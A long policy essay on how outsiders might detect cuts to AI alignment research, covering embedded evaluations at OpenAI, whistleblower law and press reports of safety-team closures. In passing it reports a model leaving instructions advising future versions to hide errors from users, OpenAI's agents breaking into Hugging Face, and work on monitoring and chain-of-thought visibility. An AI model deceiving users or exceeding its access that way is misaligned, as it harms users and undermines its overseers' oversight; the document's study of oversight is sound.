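Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions, which cover training, evaluations, internal use and whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt. OpenAI has already found that its GPT-5.6 Sol model began leaving instructions during training that advised future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

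METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment. A second METR project, on monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to find deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

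The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, with no announced end date | Six people for four months | Approved staff for six weeks |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can ask for others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
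| Internal messages and systems | About the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected data and models; no access to Slack, OpenAI's messaging tool | Selected models, tests and documents; no access to Slack |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in narrow categories; METR can object publicly | OpenAI can request it for confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
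| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on the use of staff conversations | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo's limits on conversations with employees matter most for anyone trying to learn about a cut. According to the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. An employee whom OpenAI hasn't authorised can approach the assessors, but OpenAI must be told before they have a substantive conversation. Under that rule, a researcher who wanted to complain that the alignment team had lost its chips would probably keep quiet.

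The public terms barely cover termination. The conditions in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* allow disputes to go up to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but don't specify when either side may end the pilot. OpenAI's protocols have sections on scope, disputes and publication, but none headed termination. OpenAI hardly needs such a rule, because the engagements are short and it can decline to renew them.

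Transluce has some protection. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. It will report publicly which requests for more access OpenAI refused. It will also give the board committee its complete findings, so the committee could read about a problem with an internal model even if the public report has to leave it out.

### The dispute over employee-like access

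Many safety researchers objected that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the narrow scopes and the lack of access to Slack. She also thought that only two of the four assessors could really talk to employees, who often tell investigators what to look for. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company dismissed him, said that Altman had overpromised and that OpenAI wanted to walk back the promise quietly.

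OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It described the access as deep and added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

The critics are right about Altman's promise. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access, and ordinary employees don't need permission to talk to most colleagues. The lack of an industry standard is a fair reason to start with a small pilot, but Altman made his promise without such a standard, and Anthropic had already offered METR more access. A pilot can still find serious problems, as the summer review of the monitoring system did.

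The dispute sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He also said he was disappointed at an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Nightingale judged the access insufficient for the questions Apollo was supposed to answer.

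EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had said earlier that the pilot's terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, so Apollo knew it was accepting a compromise. But in November OpenAI had announced access to several models and to records of their internal use, so access to one part of one model's training would be less than even OpenAI had announced. Chen's reply does not rule out more access later.

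As of early December, neither Apollo nor Transluce appeared to have published any findings from these pilots. Apollo was still negotiating, and Transluce's six weeks were only due to begin that month.

### Whether an assessor would notice a cut

None of the announced remits covers staffing, computing power or the priority of safety work. Apollo, METR and Transluce will examine models, training runs and tests at OpenAI, and Goodfire will help with the research. As thezvi objected, none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI could halve its long-term alignment research and, in the same month, get a clean report from Apollo on every question in Apollo's remit.

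METR's position at Anthropic is better, because it may publish assessments of the company's practices as well as its models. An assessor with that remit who can see what an employee sees could reasonably ask how many alignment researchers left this year and whether alignment experiments still get chips. METR could therefore make outsiders more likely to learn of a change and to recognise it as a cut. For example, if eight researchers moved to a product team, METR could tell whether they still worked on alignment, which their job titles would not show.

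The obvious obstacle is redaction, because Anthropic gives information about computing power as an example of what is commercially sensitive. But outsiders could detect a cut from alignment's share of computing power, without knowing the total, which may well be sensitive. If METR reported that alignment had 6% of R&D computing power in one quarter and 4% in the next, readers would know its share had fallen by a third, and rivals would learn almost nothing about the size of Anthropic's training runs. Anthropic published its own figure for one week in July, so it can hardly object in principle.

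Access that a company grants is a weaker check than access required by law, even if the company never withdraws it. A company planning to cut alignment research can wait until a six-week pilot ends. Assessors know that they may lose the next invitation if they publish an embarrassing report, and refusing payment doesn't remove that worry. The risk is greatest for findings outside the agreed remit, because the company can most easily call reporting them a breach of the terms.

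Apollo's complaint shows that this pressure doesn't always silence assessors. Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the agreements, Apollo publicly accused it of narrowing the access, although its team still needed OpenAI's cooperation for months. The right to describe such limits gives a company more reason not to shut assessors out. But readers of the complaint could tell only that OpenAI was restricting access, not whether it was hiding a neglected research programme or just protecting trade secrets.

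Outside assessors could make some cuts easier. Goodfire's researchers will do interpretability work that OpenAI might otherwise need its own staff for, and Transluce will check the quality of tests, which an internal team could also do. This adds to OpenAI's safety work as long as the company doesn't shrink its own teams. If it later did, it could cite the assessors as evidence of its commitment to safety, much as it could cite its grant to the British fund.

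The most useful assessment for detecting whether alignment researchers have lost authority may come in 2027. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment of about eight weeks, though they have not yet settled the details. Transluce would learn how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model. If OpenAI goes through with it, an outsider could check whether the alignment researchers' findings ever delay a launch.

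## Employees who report cuts or unsafe practice

A researcher whose experiments suddenly have to wait two weeks for chips knows something has changed long before an assessor or reporter could find out. Employees also tend to know whether the company's explanation is true. Fortune could report that OpenAI's Superalignment team never got its promised computing power only because about half a dozen insiders talked.

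An employee who learns of a cut can complain inside the company, report it to a public authority, tell an outside expert or talk to the press. (Some simply resign, with or without a statement.) American law offers some protection for internal complaints and reports to authorities, but almost none for disclosures to outside experts or the press. Most employees in California work "at will", which means that the employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid. The company may therefore fire someone for an unprotected report even if the report was legal, and may sue if it contained trade secrets.

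### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and didn't allow them to mention the promise. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused although he had nearly $2 million at stake (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

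Vox published the terms on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI said it would release former employees from their promises.

Exposure clearly changed OpenAI's conduct quickly. But the company gave up only a threat that it said it had never carried out. Restoring a research team's chips, by contrast, would mean taking them from a product. The documents also made the terms indisputable, whereas a company can nearly always describe a cut as a reorganisation. And the story depended on someone being willing to risk $2 million. Nobody can say how many people signed before Kokotajlo refused, or what they would otherwise have told outsiders about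 OpenAI's safety work.

Jacob Hilton, another former employee, credited OpenAI for the change but warned that staff might still fear being fired or sued for damages, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety call for right to warn*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal. They asked companies for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and for a promise not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

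OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories accused the company of recklessness without giving many details. The complaint was reasonable, but people protesting confidentiality agreements may still be bound by them.

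Anonymous OpenAI employees also filed a complaint with the SEC. Five senators then asked Altman about agreements that might keep staff from reporting risks to regulators, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. The Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* asked whether the company itself followed the rules against retaliation that it imposed on its suppliers.

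### What the law protects

California's SB 53 covers some of the dangers that concerned the 2024 signatories. It protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control of a model. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for making a protected report, or use a contract to prevent them from making one.

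The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

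Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and tell their officers and directors about the reports every quarter. A board could therefore learn of a danger that managers had ignored. But anonymity is of limited use on a small team, because if only four people knew about a decision, the company can guess who reported it.

The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the company must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Proving retaliation is difficult. Sayidali and colleagues note that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee,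 which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of people it covers and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). California's general whistleblower law still protects almost any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, including SB 53, to an authority or a superior. The narrow definition therefore does the most harm when an employee outside the group sees a serious danger that breaks no law.

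A broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is before Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with bipartisan support on 15 May 2025. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect contractors and current and former employees who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. Reports to Congress, the Justice Department or the employee's boss would qualify, and someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2025).

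The bill has many supporters but has made little progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists a letter from 22 groups to the chairman of the committee that has to consider it. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast-track procedure that a single senator can block. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November.

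If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and they have signalled that they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That may improve the bill's chances, though incoming committee leaders were already arguing over who should handle AI.

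From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the general EU whistleblower directive to violations of the Act. The directive protects contractors, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. It also protects some statements to the public, which SB 53 does not. A person can go public if an earlier report to an authority brought no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. The main drawback is that most of the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States.

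| Who receives the report | SB 53 | Federal bill, if Congress passes it | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager or internal channel | Covered employees only | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Yes, for suspected violations of the AI Act |
| A public authority | The attorney general or a federal authority | Congress or the Justice Department | National authorities and EU bodies |
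| An outside expert or the press | No | No | Only a public disclosure that meets the conditions |

### An engineer learns of a cut

Suppose an engineer at a company in San Francisco runs the software that divides chips among research teams. She finds that the alignment team's allocation has fallen by half, thinks this is dangerous, and tells her manager.

SB 53 probably doesn't protect her. She allocates chips rather than managing the risk of a critical safety incident, so she may not be a covered employee. An alignment researcher with the same information would have a better chance of being covered, but would still need to point to a specific and substantial danger. Understanding the models of 2029 less well is a serious worry, but it is hard to connect to a particular incident that could kill 50 people. The cut doesn't violate SB 53 either, because the law sets no minimum for alignment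 research and companies' safety frameworks don't promise one.

Small changes to the facts would help the engineer a great deal. If the company's framework had promised the team a fixed share of computing power, providing only half of it could violate SB 53, and California's general whistleblower law would protect her whether or not she was a covered employee. The same would be true if the company had made a materially false public statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, such as a claim that the team's resources were unchanged. If the lost chips had been running the monitors for powerful agents already in use inside the company, a covered employee could plausibly describe a specific danger. And if the company had misled investors about its alignment spending, federal securities law might protect a report to the SEC.

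The federal bill would give little protection to the engineer in the original example, because it also requires a specific danger, a security vulnerability or a violation of federal law. An engineer in Paris would be somewhat better protected if her employer had signed the EU's code of practice and so promised appropriate resources for managing severe risks. She could reasonably suspect that halving the allocation broke the AI Act, and the directive would protect her even if she was wrong. That argument works better for a team that manages present risks than for one doing long-term research. British law covers Google DeepMind's staff in London and protects reports that somebody's health or safety is likely to be endangered. It has no threshold of 50 casualties, but a judge might still find the danger too remote.

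The engineer in San Francisco may be safest talking to an outside assessor, if her employer allows it. Under Anthropic's terms for METR, for example, she could mention the change to a METR employee without breaking a rule. But the company can withdraw this permission, and no whistleblower law guarantees it.

Lawmakers could protect employees who report cuts to alignment research without changing any whistleblower law. If companies had to disclose how much computing power they use for this research, a false figure would be a violation, and existing California law would protect any employee who reported it. The employee would no longer have to prove that the cut was dangerous, only that she had reason to think the published figure was wrong.

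### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The New York Times reported the exchange on 29 September, and *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how members of Congress later took it up.

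The two employees had found the right problem, weak monitoring, and told people with the power to fix it, but the release schedule took priority. Legal protection could not have changed that, because it prevents a company from punishing an employee but doesn't oblige anyone to act on the warning. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had just cut its monitoring, but a complaint about a cut could easily fail in the same way.

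The public learned of the warnings more than two months after the breach. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI for information about the incident, but its reply of 31 August didn't mention the warnings. Two days later, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because OpenAI hadn't released the logs that the lawmakers wanted. Casar didn't yet know about the warnings, so he couldn't object to their omission. OpenAI would have found it harder to avoid a written question about whether any employee had raised concerns.

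### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees can also speak publicly without revealing anything confidential. In the summer of 2026, staff at the major AI developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asked the US government to pace AI development so that safety research could keep up. In a post quoted by thezvi, Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed, and guessed that the signatories were about 8–10% of all employees at frontier AI companies. 394 of them worked at OpenAI.

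Only 13 people had signed the 2024 letter, and the larger number on the newer one makes each signatory safer. If a company punished five signatories to warn the others, someone on a list of 13 would have a 38% chance of being among them, compared with about 1% on a list of 394. A company would also find it awkward to punish several hundred employees for an opinion its own chief executive shares, and Altman had agreed by September that the frontier should be paced.

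The letter concerns the speed of the whole industry, so outsiders couldn't learn from it whether any company had cut its alignment research. A similar letter from one company's alignment team could reveal such a cut. If 40 members signed a statement that they no longer had the resources to do their work, reporters would know what to ask the company, and the team wouldn't have to disclose the size of any chip allocation. The company could still treat the statement as a breach of confidentiality, which is a bigger risk for 40 people than for 394.

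### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was trying to persuade AI companies to agree on limits on models that people can't monitor.

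Both men had long argued for preserving a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. Investigators had used these notes to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. Newer designs may let models reason longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs, and Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one by August. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

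On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI called them to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. The Wall Street Journal reported these details in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

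Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in a published letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied that they were the source of the article, which they said had undermined their work. Korbak had tried to follow rules that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation. Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting, and she says its IT department failed to remove the access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

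OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. They wrote that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter". They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and agreed with the researchers that models should stay monitorable. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, though this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself.

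Neither side has proved its case. The researchers' version is more detailed, and OpenAI could check much of it against its own records, such as Wang's requests to the IT department. But the researchers have an obvious interest in being believed, and their disappearing messages make part of their account impossible to verify. Korbak calls such messages a basic security practice, and in much of Silicon Valley they are, but a company investigating a leak will still wonder what was in them. Greenblatt denies having passed confidential information to The Information.

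OpenAI's version is hard to judge because it is so vague. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote on X that the company had blamed the way he communicated with METR but had given him no details. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to describe the alleged breach in public, but they wouldn't have stopped it from giving each researcher a written explanation in private. The three say they never received one.

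OpenAI probably didn't break whistleblower law by dismissing the researchers. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, explained that California law protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private groups or the press. He doubted that it should protect such disclosures to outside safety organisations, and reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. His explanation of the law applies to the researchers' conversations with Greenblatt and METR. They had also raised concerns inside the company, and the law might help them if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for doing so and if those concerns met its tests for danger or illegality.

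On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to do so in future, and to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They sent 11 sets of questions and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer.

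OpenAI did not appear to have answered publicly by early December. The lawmakers belonged to the minority party, so they had no power to compel a reply. After January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. California's attorney general can already act, and ITPro reported that he sued OpenAI in November over what he described as a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. His office is also one of the authorities employees can report to under SB 53.

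### Silence and confidentiality

Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. He isn't a neutral witness, and frightened employees seldom confirm such things on the record. Still, the claim is easy to believe. Suppose a researcher would lose $2 million in salary and unvested shares if OpenAI dismissed her. When she thinks that sharing a concern with an outside expert carries a 1% risk of dismissal, the expected cost is $20,000. If the events of October raise her estimate to 10%, it is $200,000, while nearly all the benefit of speaking still goes to other people. (The figures are invented.)

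The dismissals can frighten other employees even if OpenAI didn't intend them to. Staff know that the company dismissed three people who talked to outsiders as part of their jobs, but they don't know which conversation, message or document it objected to. A cautious employee will therefore avoid everything that resembles what the three did, including things OpenAI would have allowed. A precise public reason would have frightened fewer people, even if it had made the company look worse.

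OpenAI has dismissed a safety researcher over contact with outsiders before. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, mainly, it said, for sharing a document with outside researchers. He had earlier received a warning for giving the board a memo on weak security, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner says, according to the same post, that the company told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. If he is right, even reporting internally to the board didn't protect him. That account comes from him alone, but it makes the denial in OpenAI's 2026 statement harder to accept without evidence.

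There are still good reasons for confidentiality. The design of a new model can be worth billions of dollars to a rival, and if a design that makes models harder to monitor leaks, other companies could copy it, which is what Balesni was trying to prevent. Companies will also let assessors see more if they trust their own staff not to share information informally. Anthropic has been more open with METR than OpenAI has, but it still withholds model architecture. Most employers would punish a safety researcher who leaked a design, whatever the motive.

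But employees may stay silent about much more than this argument justifies. An employee can report that the alignment team has lost half its chips without describing any model's architecture. A company that wanted to protect only its designs could tell its staff so in writing and list the safety topics they may discuss with named organisations. The three researchers asked for such rules, which thezvi called an early test of whether OpenAI meant what it had said about openness. OpenAI's November terms for its outside assessors include some rules of this kind, but they apply only to those engagements.

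## Press reports of safety-team closures

When employees do talk about a cut, the public usually hears of it through a reporter. Between March 2023 and August 2026, the press reported that Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI had closed or dispersed six teams that worked on AI safety or ethics. Only OpenAI's Superalignment team worked mainly on alignment research, but the other five cases still show how quickly such news gets out, who reveals it and how companies explain it.

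### Six teams in three and a half years

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, but a reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, told the team that Microsoft's top executives were pressing him to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very fast. One member asked him to reconsider, and he declined. He said the team was "evolving" rather than going away, because product teams would take over more of its work. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned in an online meeting that Microsoft was eliminating the team. Platformer, a technology newsletter that had obtained a recording of Montgomery's earlier meeting, reported these details in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Hein (2023),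 in *Microsoft Cuts AI Ethics and Society Team as Part of Layoffs*, dates the Platformer article to 13 March.

Meta's Responsible AI team also shrank before Meta broke it up. The team started with 30 people in 2020, grew to nearly 40 and then fell to about 25, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, which summarises a Business Insider report. Its work had meanwhile shifted towards keeping Meta out of legal trouble, a change that a former head of Meta's AI group called reasonable. In November 2023, after The Information broke the news, Meta confirmed that it was dispersing the team, according to Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023).

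OpenAI's Superalignment team lost both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in one week of May 2024. That Friday, Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had been short of computing power despite the 20% pledge. The same day, OpenAI confirmed to reporters that it was folding the team into its wider research, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that OpenAI said this change had begun "weeks ago". If so, it began before the two leaders left, and their departure can't have been the original reason for it. Altman replied to Leike that he was right and the company had a lot more to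 do. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then wrote that they were willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was resigning and that other teams would absorb his staff. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready. He left partly because of limits on what he could publish, but he parted on good terms and said he was excited to see OpenAI invest more in safety. In his message to colleagues, reprinted in the Obsolete Newsletter's *OpenAI is nothing without its people*, he named the new manager of the team's economists and said that some projects would go to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam.

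OpenAI broke up the mission alignment team too, about sixteen months later, and gave Achiam the title of "chief futurist". Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the group's job as promoting the company's mission. TechCrunch's article circulated with two different openings. Ropek (2026), *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, describes the team as working to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, while the version quoted on the website Ftrain describes it as explaining the mission to the public and to employees. If the second description is right, dissolving the team was hardly a cut to alignment research. But anyone following the projects Brundage had handed over would now have to trace them through a second reorganisation, and Achiam had left OpenAI by August.

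The sixth case, the reported closure of OpenAI's Preparedness team, is disputed. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the team was closed and includes the company's denial.

| Team | Size | Date of change | Earliest known report | Delay | Where members went | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society | About 30 in 2020, 7 at the end | 6 March 2023 | Platformer, 13 March 2023 | 7 days | Most moved elsewhere in October 2022; Microsoft laid off the rest | More people work on responsible AI in other teams |
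| Meta, Responsible AI | Nearly 40 at its peak, later about 25 | November 2023 | The Information, by 18 November 2023 | Unknown | Mostly to generative AI, some to AI infrastructure | Staff should be closer to product development |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | Unknown | Spring 2024 | Bloomberg, 17 May 2024 | "Weeks", by OpenAI's account | Other research teams; several people resigned | Closer integration with research |
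| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Unknown | October 2024 | Brundage, October 2024 | None | Economists to the chief economist, the rest to various teams | None |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | 7 | Early 2026 | Platformer, by 11 February 2026 | Some weeks | Other teams | Routine reorganisation |
| OpenAI, Preparedness (disputed) | Unknown | End of July 2026 | Financial Times, by 16 August 2026 | About two weeks | Senior staff in existing teams took over its duties | "Streamlining"; OpenAI denies disbanding it |

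Heise's *Artificial General Intelligence* is the source for OpenAI's silence about its reasons in the Brundage case.

### How quickly closures become public

Where the delay can be estimated, news of a closure seems to have come out within weeks, much faster than for the old corporate laboratories, whose decline took years to document. A closure usually removes a name from the organisation chart and affects several people at once, so a reporter needs only one of them to talk.

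The press pays less attention when a team shrinks than when it closes. Microsoft's ethics team was down to about seven people by October 2022, but the public seems to have learned this five months later, when the company closed the team. If Microsoft had kept those seven people, it might have kept the earlier reduction quiet. Similarly, the press reported in detail on the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power only after OpenAI had disbanded the team.

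The table also understates the typical delay, because it leaves out closures that are still secret. Suppose companies closed ten small teams in 2024, and five of the closures became public within two weeks while the other five are still secret two years later. The table would show an average delay of at most two weeks.

### Who breaks the news

Reporters broke the news in four of the six cases, and Brundage broke it in a fifth. OpenAI confirmed to the press that it had ended its Superalignment team, but only after both of the team's leaders had resigned and its future was an obvious question. None of the three companies seems to have announced a closure before someone else brought it up.

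A few specialised outlets do much of this reporting, and larger outlets often follow them. Platformer was the first to report two of the six closures. In the Microsoft case, *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) appeared in Fortune a day after Platformer's story and credited it. Losing Platformer or The Information might matter more than losing a local newspaper did in the study by Heese and colleagues, because other outlets were repeating what these two had found.

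Such outlets depend on employees willing to pass on a recording or a memo. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, which may have made its staff less willing to do so.

### Whether coverage fades

The press has not obviously lost interest in such closures. In February 2026 Platformer ran an exclusive and TechCrunch an article on the end of a safety team, even though it had only seven people and probably did little safety research. That August the Financial Times reported on Preparedness, and within days Dent (2026) summarised the report for the technology site Engadget in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Foreign outlets followed, including an Italian news agency (Adnkronos, *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*) and an Israeli business paper (Calcalist, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic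 AI risks*).

But editors had other reasons to run that story. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, and OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing that might value it at $1 trillion. A quiet month would have been a better test of whether readers and editors had tired of the subject.

Repeated closures seem to have changed how reporters cover them. Adnkronos lists three earlier closures at OpenAI but calls Preparedness the third team to go, and concludes that the pattern can hardly be a coincidence. The Next Web also counts Preparedness as the third, because it leaves out Mission Alignment. People who have read several such articles will be quicker to take the next reorganisation for a cut, which raises q. This helps to deter cuts only if readers can still recognise a reorganisation that isn't a cut, because a company that expects the same headline whether or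 not it continues the work has less reason to continue it.

### A LinkedIn post in April 2025

OpenAI's Preparedness team had a history of unannounced changes well before the dispute of 2026. The company set up the team in 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophes. In July 2024 it told staff that it had moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to another research role. The Information reported the move about a week later in Palazzolo's article *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*.

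His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, wrote on LinkedIn in April 2025 that he had become an "intern" at OpenAI and was back to building software after years in management. He had made the change three weeks earlier, to work on healthcare applications. Obsolete reported it the day after the post, in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

When Obsolete asked about the change, OpenAI described a larger reorganisation. It had recently put all safety governance under an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, and several teams now shared the preparedness work. The public learned about these changes to OpenAI's defences against catastrophic risk partly because Candela had updated his career profile. If he had waited six months to update it, the disclosure could easily have been delayed by as long.

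This may not have been a cut. A spokesperson said that Candela had helped prepare the new version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published the same day, and would probably stay involved in some way. He may just have wanted to write code again. But the framework did not name the members of the advisory group, and a former employee told Obsolete that even inside OpenAI, "I could never really tell what we had promised", or who was working on it.

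OpenAI's senior safety staff had been changing quickly in any case. In late May 2024, less than two weeks after the news about Superalignment, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was forming a Safety and Security Committee to advise on critical decisions. Obsolete names five senior employees among the committee's original members. By April 2025, only two of them, the head of security and the chief scientist, were still in the same or similar jobs. An outsider who checked only whether OpenAI still had a safety committee would have missed this turnover.

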